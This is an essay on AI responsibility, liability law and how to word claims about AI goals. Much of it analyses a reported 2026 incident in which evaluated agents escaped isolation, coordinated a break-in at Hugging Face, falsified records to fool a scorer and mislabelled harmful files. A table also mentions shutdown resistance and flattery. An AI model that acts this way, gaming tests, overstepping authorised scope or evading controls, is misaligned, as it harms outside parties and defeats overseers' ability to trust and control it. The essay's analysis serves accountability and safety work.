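The critics are partly right, because saying that an AI system acted towards a goal helps to meet the first condition of this definition. But it doesn't help to meet the second, which depends on what people did. List thinks someone can be responsible for a system's action by knowingly operating it, by authorising its use, or by designing it. A company that wants to claim a gap still has to show that its staff did all of these things with proper care.

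Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of machines that learn cannot be responsible for behaviour they had no way to predict. List thinks unpredictability alone doesn't excuse them, though he accepts that responsibility gaps are possible. List's view seems right, because releasing a machine that nobody can predict is itself a choice. Someone who lets an unfamiliar animal loose in a playground can't escape blame by saying nobody knew what it would do.

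### Moral machines or someone to pay

List would close the ferry company's gap by holding the company itself responsible. In his view, some things that do damage, such as hurricanes, can't be held responsible for it. To be responsible, an entity must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs, and control what it does. He thinks many companies meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can give them reasons to change course.

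List suggests a similar rule for AI in high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance and war. Regulators should allow an autonomous system there only if it meets the conditions for responsibility, or if a legal representative takes full responsibility for what it does. Money or insurance would back that responsibility, so nobody could avoid paying by saying "the algorithm did it". Where a moral machine is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

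Building the moral machine would be hard. Developers could write moral rules into a system, which makes its compliance easier to check but requires them to state the rules precisely. They could instead train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but is harder to verify. List also mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. The device would help investigators learn what the system was doing and what its operators had told it to do.

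*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper for the journal Philosophy & Technology, disputes both halves of his rule. A diagnostic program might make far fewer mistakes than doctors yet be incapable of moral judgment. Banning it for that incapacity would lead to avoidable deaths, and regulators could instead monitor how well it works and withdraw it if it became dangerous. This is a convincing objection to requiring that machines be moral, but List's rule would also allow the program if someone accepted liability for it.

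The comment's second objection is that it's unfair to make someone pay to fill a gap in responsibility. By assumption, nobody is fully responsible, so whoever pays bears more than their share. Company directors agreed to take on a legal role, but no one has yet done so for AI systems. If the developer ends up paying because the law already holds companies responsible for their products, then List hasn't identified a problem specific to AI. The comment proposes no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients injured by medical AI without declaring anyone liable.

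The charge of unfairness is less persuasive, because liability to pay is not the same as blame. The operator of a nuclear power station generally has to compensate people for an accident even if its staff did everything right, and it can buy insurance and include the cost in the price of electricity. A nuclear accident could be at least as bad as an AI-guided military strike gone wrong, so strict liability already covers harms that large, despite the doubt expressed in the comment. But if every developer pays the same insurance premium, a careless one gains nothing by becoming careful.

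### Are companies the right model for blame?

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that corporate responsibility is relevant only as a legal precedent. They reject the idea behind the responsibility gap, that a bad event comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear.

Their main point is that companies act through people, and AI systems don't. A mortgage program that discriminates will go on doing so after its programmer gives up his racist beliefs, just as a language model keeps running after its makers lose interest in it. Most arguments about punishing companies depend on the people inside them, and a machine has no people inside it. For example, a fine may push a company's shareholders to supervise the managers, or it may hurt cleaners who did nothing wrong.

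Bhargava and Velasquez grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs and intentions, but deny that this makes them responsible for harm. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to murder a rival. The toddler in his arms mistakes a real gun for a toy and shoots the rival first. The boss did not murder anyone, because his intention didn't cause the death. Likewise, a company's harmful aim doesn't by itself make it responsible for a particular harm. We would also have to show that the aim led to the harm.

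This supports keeping goals and blame apart, and it doesn't affect the argument from precedent, which is about goals. They are less convincing when they deny that blaming a machine could let people escape responsibility. They reason that no human performs the machine's act, so there is nobody to excuse, and that people's responsibility for designing the machine is a separate question. But the critics worry that the public will stop asking that question. An airline that blames its chatbot benefits if the public stops asking, even if no employee wrote the chatbot's answer.

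They also ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a death, and whether we should infect it with a computer virus as punishment. When a court fines a company, somebody feels the loss, usually the shareholders, but current machines, they say, feel nothing. List would not find this decisive, because his conditions for responsibility don't mention feeling. But if blame is supposed to hurt, a system without experience could be pointless to blame even if it had a goal.

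### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the question of machine responsibility. They start from the view that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If a company is liable only when someone intended the harm, it could then escape liability by giving the work to a program.

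To close the loophole, Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which don't depend on what someone actually intended. A court can presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, ask whether they took reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable. These standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, because the program acts on their behalf. Replacing an employee with a program should not reduce the care a company owes to others.

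An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction, there may be no such state of mind to prove. Under an objective standard, liability would depend instead on whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent such inventions. A referee of List's paper similarly suggested that an owner could answer for an AI system's unreasonable conduct much as an employer answers for an employee's, even if the system could not understand moral reasons.

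Although Ayres and Balkin deny that AI has intentions, their proposal works equally well if it has goals in the functional sense. Evidence of a goal can even strengthen the case against the company. American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula by Judge Learned Hand, on which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the harm.

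Saying that a system has a goal can make the duty of the people behind it stricter. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system to collect unpaid bills, and the system might break into customers' email accounts to find out who has money, which would do $2 million of damage. A check that would prevent this costs $25,000 a year. If the wholesaler reasonably puts the chance of a break-in at 1 in 200 a year, the expected annual damage is $10,000, and leaving out the check is not negligent. Then a test shows that the system keeps looking for a way into the accounts after a first attempt fails. The wholesaler now has reason to say that the system will work around a block to get the money, which is a statement about its goal. If this raises the estimate to 1 in 50, the expected annual damage is $40,000, and leaving out the check becomes negligent.

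The common law has long held an owner liable when his dog bites someone, if he knew that the dog tended to attack people. Saying that the dog wanted to bite does not excuse him.

Objective standards still leave hard cases. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the victim recovers nothing under a negligence rule, and a strict liability rule raises the comment's question of who should pay. Cases can also be hard when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a third uses the product, because each may say that another should have run the test.

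### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, and so can, for example, own property or be a party to a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for damage they caused. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

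Chesterman's main objection to making AI systems legal persons is a legal version of the critics' worry that the people behind them will escape responsibility. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which might own nothing. The car would be a "synthetic front" for the people who made it. Companies also don't need their software to be a legal person to do business through it, because American law already recognises contracts made by electronic agents without treating the agents as persons. Chesterman would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems and set aside money for possible harm.

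Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, also writing in 2026, are more willing to create a new legal entity. Their A-corp would at least have property for a victim to claim. But if an A-corp with $10,000 did $1 million of damage, its victims would be left $990,000 short, unless the law required more capital or insurance. Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if they proved necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. Under both proposals, how much a victim can recover depends on who has to provide the money, and Ayres and Balkin's standards could determine that without making the machine a person.

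Legal personality is also separate from having a goal. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, but nobody needs to think the river is trying to do anything. A chess program can try to win without having any legal status.

### Wording that names the people

We can therefore say that a system had a goal without excusing anyone, but a careless sentence can still leave people out. Suppose the wholesaler's system does break into an account. "The AI decided to hack a customer" mentions no one who could have prevented it. "The wholesaler hacked a customer" names the company, but it suggests that staff planned the break-in and omits the risk that the system may try again.

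A fuller explanation needs two statements. The first could be that the system kept trying to get into the account after its first attempt failed, because this helped it collect the debt. The second could be that the wholesaler gave the system internet access, had seen it do the same in a test, and chose not to pay for the check. The first helps people predict what the system will do next, while the second helps a court or a newspaper reader judge the wholesaler's conduct. Either could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

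Saying that a system "went rogue" or "disobeyed" suggests that its owners gave it proper instructions and it broke away from them, but an investigation may still have to find out whether that happened. "Intentionally" is risky for another reason, because people apply it more readily to harmful side effects than to helpful ones. "It kept trying" is safer, because investigators can confirm it from a log of the system's actions.

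A headline may have room for only one of the statements. After the harm, the headline should usually name the company, because readers will want to know who let it happen. A warning to other wholesalers that use the same system should put the goal first, since they need to know what the system is likely to do.

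## How should a risk from a system without experience be worded?

A warning about a system's goal is useful only if the people who receive it can tell what to expect. "The company wants profit" is often too vague for that. For example, it wouldn't have told anyone whether American cigarette makers would cut production under wartime price caps. A sound statement about a firm covers four things:

1. the outcome that the firm pursues
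2. what sustains the pursuit, such as pay, budgets or competition
3. the obstacles that the firm has already got round
4. where the pattern stops

Suppose an insurer is assessing the mining company that claimed to value safety but paid its managers by the tonne. She might write that the company tries to ship as much ore as it can because its managers' pay depends on it, that it hired lorries when a flood closed the railway, and that it has never loaded a lorry beyond the legal limit. Because she has identified the pay scheme as the cause, she knows to revise her forecast if the company starts paying managers for days without an accident, since they will probably act differently. The use of lorries shows that the company doesn't ship a lot merely because the railway makes it easy. Its compliance with the legal limit is a reason not to expect it to do whatever it takes to ship another tonne.

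The same four items work for an AI system, but training and instructions take the place of pay and budgets. Researchers can often separate the effects of training and instructions by giving the same model new instructions. If it stops pursuing the outcome, the old instructions were probably keeping it going. If it continues, training is the more likely source. The obstacles and limits have to come from observed behaviour, as they do for a firm.

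The table translates six sentences about companies and AI systems into forecasts or claims that somebody could check.

| What people say | Translation | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants market share | It will give up some profit this year to win customers from its rivals | It lets customers leave whenever that earns more this year |
| The company fears a takeover | Its directors will make it harder to buy, and will try a second defence if the first fails | A bidder appears and the directors do nothing |
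| The chatbot wants to please its users | It will agree with whatever view a user states, even if two users state opposite views | It corrects users' mistakes just as often when they seem sure of themselves |
| The model dislikes tedious work | It will choose the shorter of two dull jobs, and cut corners if it has to do the longer one | It has no preference for the shorter job and does the longer one in full |
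| The model wants to keep running | It will try more than one way to prevent a shutdown, even when it has no task left to finish | It resists only while a task is unfinished |
| The model wanted to pass the test | When the permitted route failed, it looked for other routes to a passing score | It gave up when the permitted route failed |

A model that resists shutdown only while a task is unfinished has the goal of finishing the task. Its operator could avoid the conflict by waiting, which wouldn't work if the model aimed to keep running for its own sake. The last sentence in the table describes a single event, so it supports a forecast about the next test only if whatever sustained the pursuit is still present.

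### Two definitions of wanting

Prominent writers who warn about AI define its goals without mentioning feelings. One is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook definition of an agent that Kuipers applied to corporations. In his essay *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell says that corporations, nations and thermostats can be agents, and he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The website You On AI Field Guide attributes to him a version of this definition with "what it wants" in place of "objectives", which suggests that he treats the two as equivalent.

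In a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, Russell wrote that machines have "no objectives of their own", so we give them some. He describes the danger as a very capable machine with an objective that people specified badly. He contrasts this with the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by what a system does. In *Learning to Want*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, they say an AI wants something if it "will behave as though it wants things", meaning that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. On another page, they say that artificial intelligence probably doesn't require consciousness. *The Road to Wanting* treats wanting as a matter of degree. A wasp can handle more kinds of problems than a thermostat, and evolution favoured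 animals whose strategies worked against more obstacles.

Someone using Russell's definition would ask which objective people gave the machine, while someone using Yudkowsky and Soares's would watch which outcomes it steers toward. Both would find the same goal in a route-finding program, because a programmer told it to minimise distance or time. They may find different goals in a language model, because training can leave it with tendencies that its developer didn't choose.

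Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is therefore the better guide to what a trained model is pursuing. Russell's is more useful for explaining what sustains that pursuit, because it focuses on what people rewarded and how they could have specified it better.

### How people described the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had meant to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a separate one.

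The two reports describe the agents' aim differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the program that graded the test worked. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

An agent whose only goal is an answer should stop once it has one. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up their message board, more than two days before the main attack. They kept going because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer in a forbidden way. This suggests that their goal was a passing score.

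The evidence about motives is weaker than this suggests. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave, in their written reasoning, for joining. The labelling agents could record several reasons for each attacker, and they recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 and in solutions or other agents' records for 89. When they had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

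"Seemed" is an appropriate word because the researchers had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also did the labelling with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and changed some of their report's emphasis and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI, though they stand by their conclusions.

"Believed" is easier to defend than "motivated". Wijk and colleagues say the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of each agent's actions. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents' mistaken picture of the test's rules can therefore explain why many of them investigated ways to falsify those records, which the actual rules can't.

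### Covering tracks and knowing the rules

The headline of Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) also includes the phrase "tried to cover tracks", which many readers will take to mean that the agents were hiding from people. In the tampering cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

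The difference affects what to do next, because agents that hid their actions only to get a better score would probably stop in work that nobody scores, while agents that were hiding from people would continue. But the score doesn't completely describe what happened either. A few agents gave harmful files innocent-sounding labels when they sent them to Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out having missed subtler deception. A more accurate headline would be "Agents tried to hide their cheating from the test's scorer."

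Reports also differed on what the agents knew. In July, a Fortune (2026) subheading read "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents knew the attack was outside the scope of their task. One agent had written that the user had authorised only the target server. "Knew" here means only that the agents were aware of the limit in List's sense, not that they felt guilt. OpenAI might have solved the problem by stating the rule if the agents had not known it, but since at least some did, repeating it is unlikely to be enough.

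### A warning in four parts

Some agents in the incident volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. The outcome they pursued was closer to passing scores for the group than to each agent passing its own test. Wijk and colleagues describe this as altruism towards "peers", a word that could suggest affection. The evidence only requires us to say that these agents gave up their own chances when doing so might help others.

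The technical report gives evidence of what sustained the pursuit. OpenAI found cases in training where an agent received a reward for copying a hidden answer or misusing a tool. Such behaviour became more common during at least one of the training runs for the model that drove the incident. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced unofficial communication between agents.

Stating the pattern's limits also helps. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

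A few agents held back without such changes. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the email complied.

With these findings, a warning to someone about to run a similar test could read as follows:

> If this model cannot pass a security test in the permitted way, it may try other routes to a passing score, even when it has information that they are forbidden. Training rewarded similar shortcuts. Its agents have already bypassed controls meant to isolate them. The risk is greatest when the task is impossible and the agents have a long time to work, and it appears much lower with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

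This warning depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Someone who distrusts the account could keep the first and third sentences, which have independent support, and test the model to check the rest.

### When the company is the subject

Other descriptions focus on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. This claim is about how an organisation responds to alarms, and readers can check it against the company's own documents. OpenAI's technical report records that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

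The sentence from Axios helps outsiders judge how OpenAI might handle the next alarm, and it matters for assigning blame. But another laboratory planning to run the same models would learn little from it about how they would behave there. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more useful to that laboratory because it says that "OpenAI models circumvented controls" designed to isolate them. The phrase also names the models' owner, which makes the company harder to overlook.

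The summary is less clear about goals. It describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which attributes goals to the tasks and doesn't explain what the models were trying to achieve. The technical report names the goal directly, describing agents acting "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". Given the evidence about the scorer, "getting a passing score" would have described that goal better.

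In the headline of its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "security incident during model evaluation", without saying who was responsible. The phrase would also fit a break-in by an outsider that happened to coincide with the evaluation. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, named the company, calling the incident the "OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face" (Willison, 2026). "Accidental" is fair to OpenAI's staff, who did not plan an attack, but it could mislead readers about the agents, which divided up the work and pursued it for days.

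CyberScoop (2026) wrote in its headline that the agents' behaviour "formed in May", making the behaviour the subject rather than the company or the models. This wording is cautious about minds, but readers still learn that the behaviour developed before the July test. A developer that trains models in a similar way has reason to look for the same behaviour in its own.

### The case against mental vocabulary

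Some researchers would rather avoid words such as "knew" and "motivated". Murray Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" can mislead people about systems whose basic operation is to generate likely continuations of text. He wants people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work, though he doesn't propose a complete ban on the words. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood something. He suggested giving it a meaningless label such as "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

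The critics are right that people may hear more in a mental word than the speaker has evidence for, especially when the system talks like a person. They are also right that if the cheating is the only evidence of the goal, "It cheated because it wanted to pass" explains as little as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. And a model that lists ten ways round an obstacle when a user asks for them shows that it knows them, but not that it has a goal of its own.

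A further problem is that a model's written reasoning may only imitate the way people write about their motives. Wijk and colleagues report that, on finding the message board, agents "often expressed great excitement", and quote one that wrote "OH MY GOD!" By McDermott's test, the mention of excitement is unnecessary, because replacing "expressed great excitement" with "produced exclamations" changes no forecast.

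The same test gives a different result for the agents' aim. In the most literal mechanical description, each agent repeatedly calculated probabilities for the next piece of text, selected a piece, and passed any resulting commands to other software. This description fits both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that refused, and nobody can use it to predict what an agent will do in the next test without running the model.

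A less literal description works better: "When this model cannot complete a test in the permitted way, it often takes other actions that raise its chance of a passing score." This keeps the forecast without naming a mental state. It still attributes a goal in the functional sense, which means identifying an outcome and grouping many different actions by whether they lead to it. A critic who accepts this sentence therefore agrees with the substance of the warning and objects only to the word "wants".

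Mechanical wording has an advantage when someone has measured how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI's technical report includes a graph of the rate of "out-of-bounds infrastructure probing" during training. The phrase is precise, and nobody will think it describes a feeling. But a reader who knew only that such probing had increased would have no particular reason to expect the agents to falsify their records. A reader who knew that the agents were seeking a passing score and believed the scorer would read the records could have predicted the falsification. Goal wording can therefore help predict behaviour in situations that researchers haven't measured, although such predictions are more likely to be wrong.

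People can also describe the goal in plainer terms. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators described the subject as the agents' "behavior and motivations". A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information became useful for that. This explanation makes fewer assumptions and accounts for much of what happened, but it doesn't fit the agents that sacrificed their own tasks. The phrase "complete the task" also leaves out that the instructions had ruled out the methods the agents used.

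*Machine wanting* (2013) makes the more radical objection that wants are physical things and not propositions, so a machine that runs on pure logic could never want anything or even be goal directed. On this view, "aims" would be as wrong as "wants". Yudkowsky and Soares could still keep their forecast, because they claim only that the machine will behave as though it wants things. But the paper is right to ask what physical structure drives the behaviour, because without knowing that, nobody can say with much confidence when the behaviour will end.

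### Words for aims and words for feelings

The precedent of the firm supports using "aims", "seeks", "tries", "avoids" and "works around", which all describe goals in the functional sense. "Knows" and "believes" are also acceptable when there is evidence that the system has the information and acts on it.

The precedent does not support saying that a system without experience "resents", "fears" or "hates" something. People say that a company fears a takeover, but the translation in the table describes only what the company's directors will do, and most listeners probably don't take "fears" literally. They may take it literally when the sentence is about a chatbot.

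Words for feelings can also produce bad forecasts. Someone who thinks an AI system hates people will expect it to harm them even when it gains nothing. A system that seeks a passing score will leave people alone if they have nothing to do with the score, but may harm them if they get in its way. Someone who thinks the system resents people will look for something they did to it. But Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents that attacked it, which chose it as a possible source of information about the test.

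The word "fears" is misleading in a similar way. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, argued for building machines with "no fear of death, no distracting loves and hates". Such a machine might still avoid a shutdown that would keep it from finishing a job. Giving the job to another machine might prevent this, but reassurance would not.

Denying that a system has bad feelings can mislead people too. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that its models were not acting with malicious intent. That is probably true, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

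"Wants" is acceptable if the speaker can explain what it means, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. A headline has no room for that explanation, so "tries to" is better there, and it is usually just as short. An engineer can check the claim "The model tries to pass tests by forbidden methods", and a reader who believes machines feel nothing has no reason to dismiss it.
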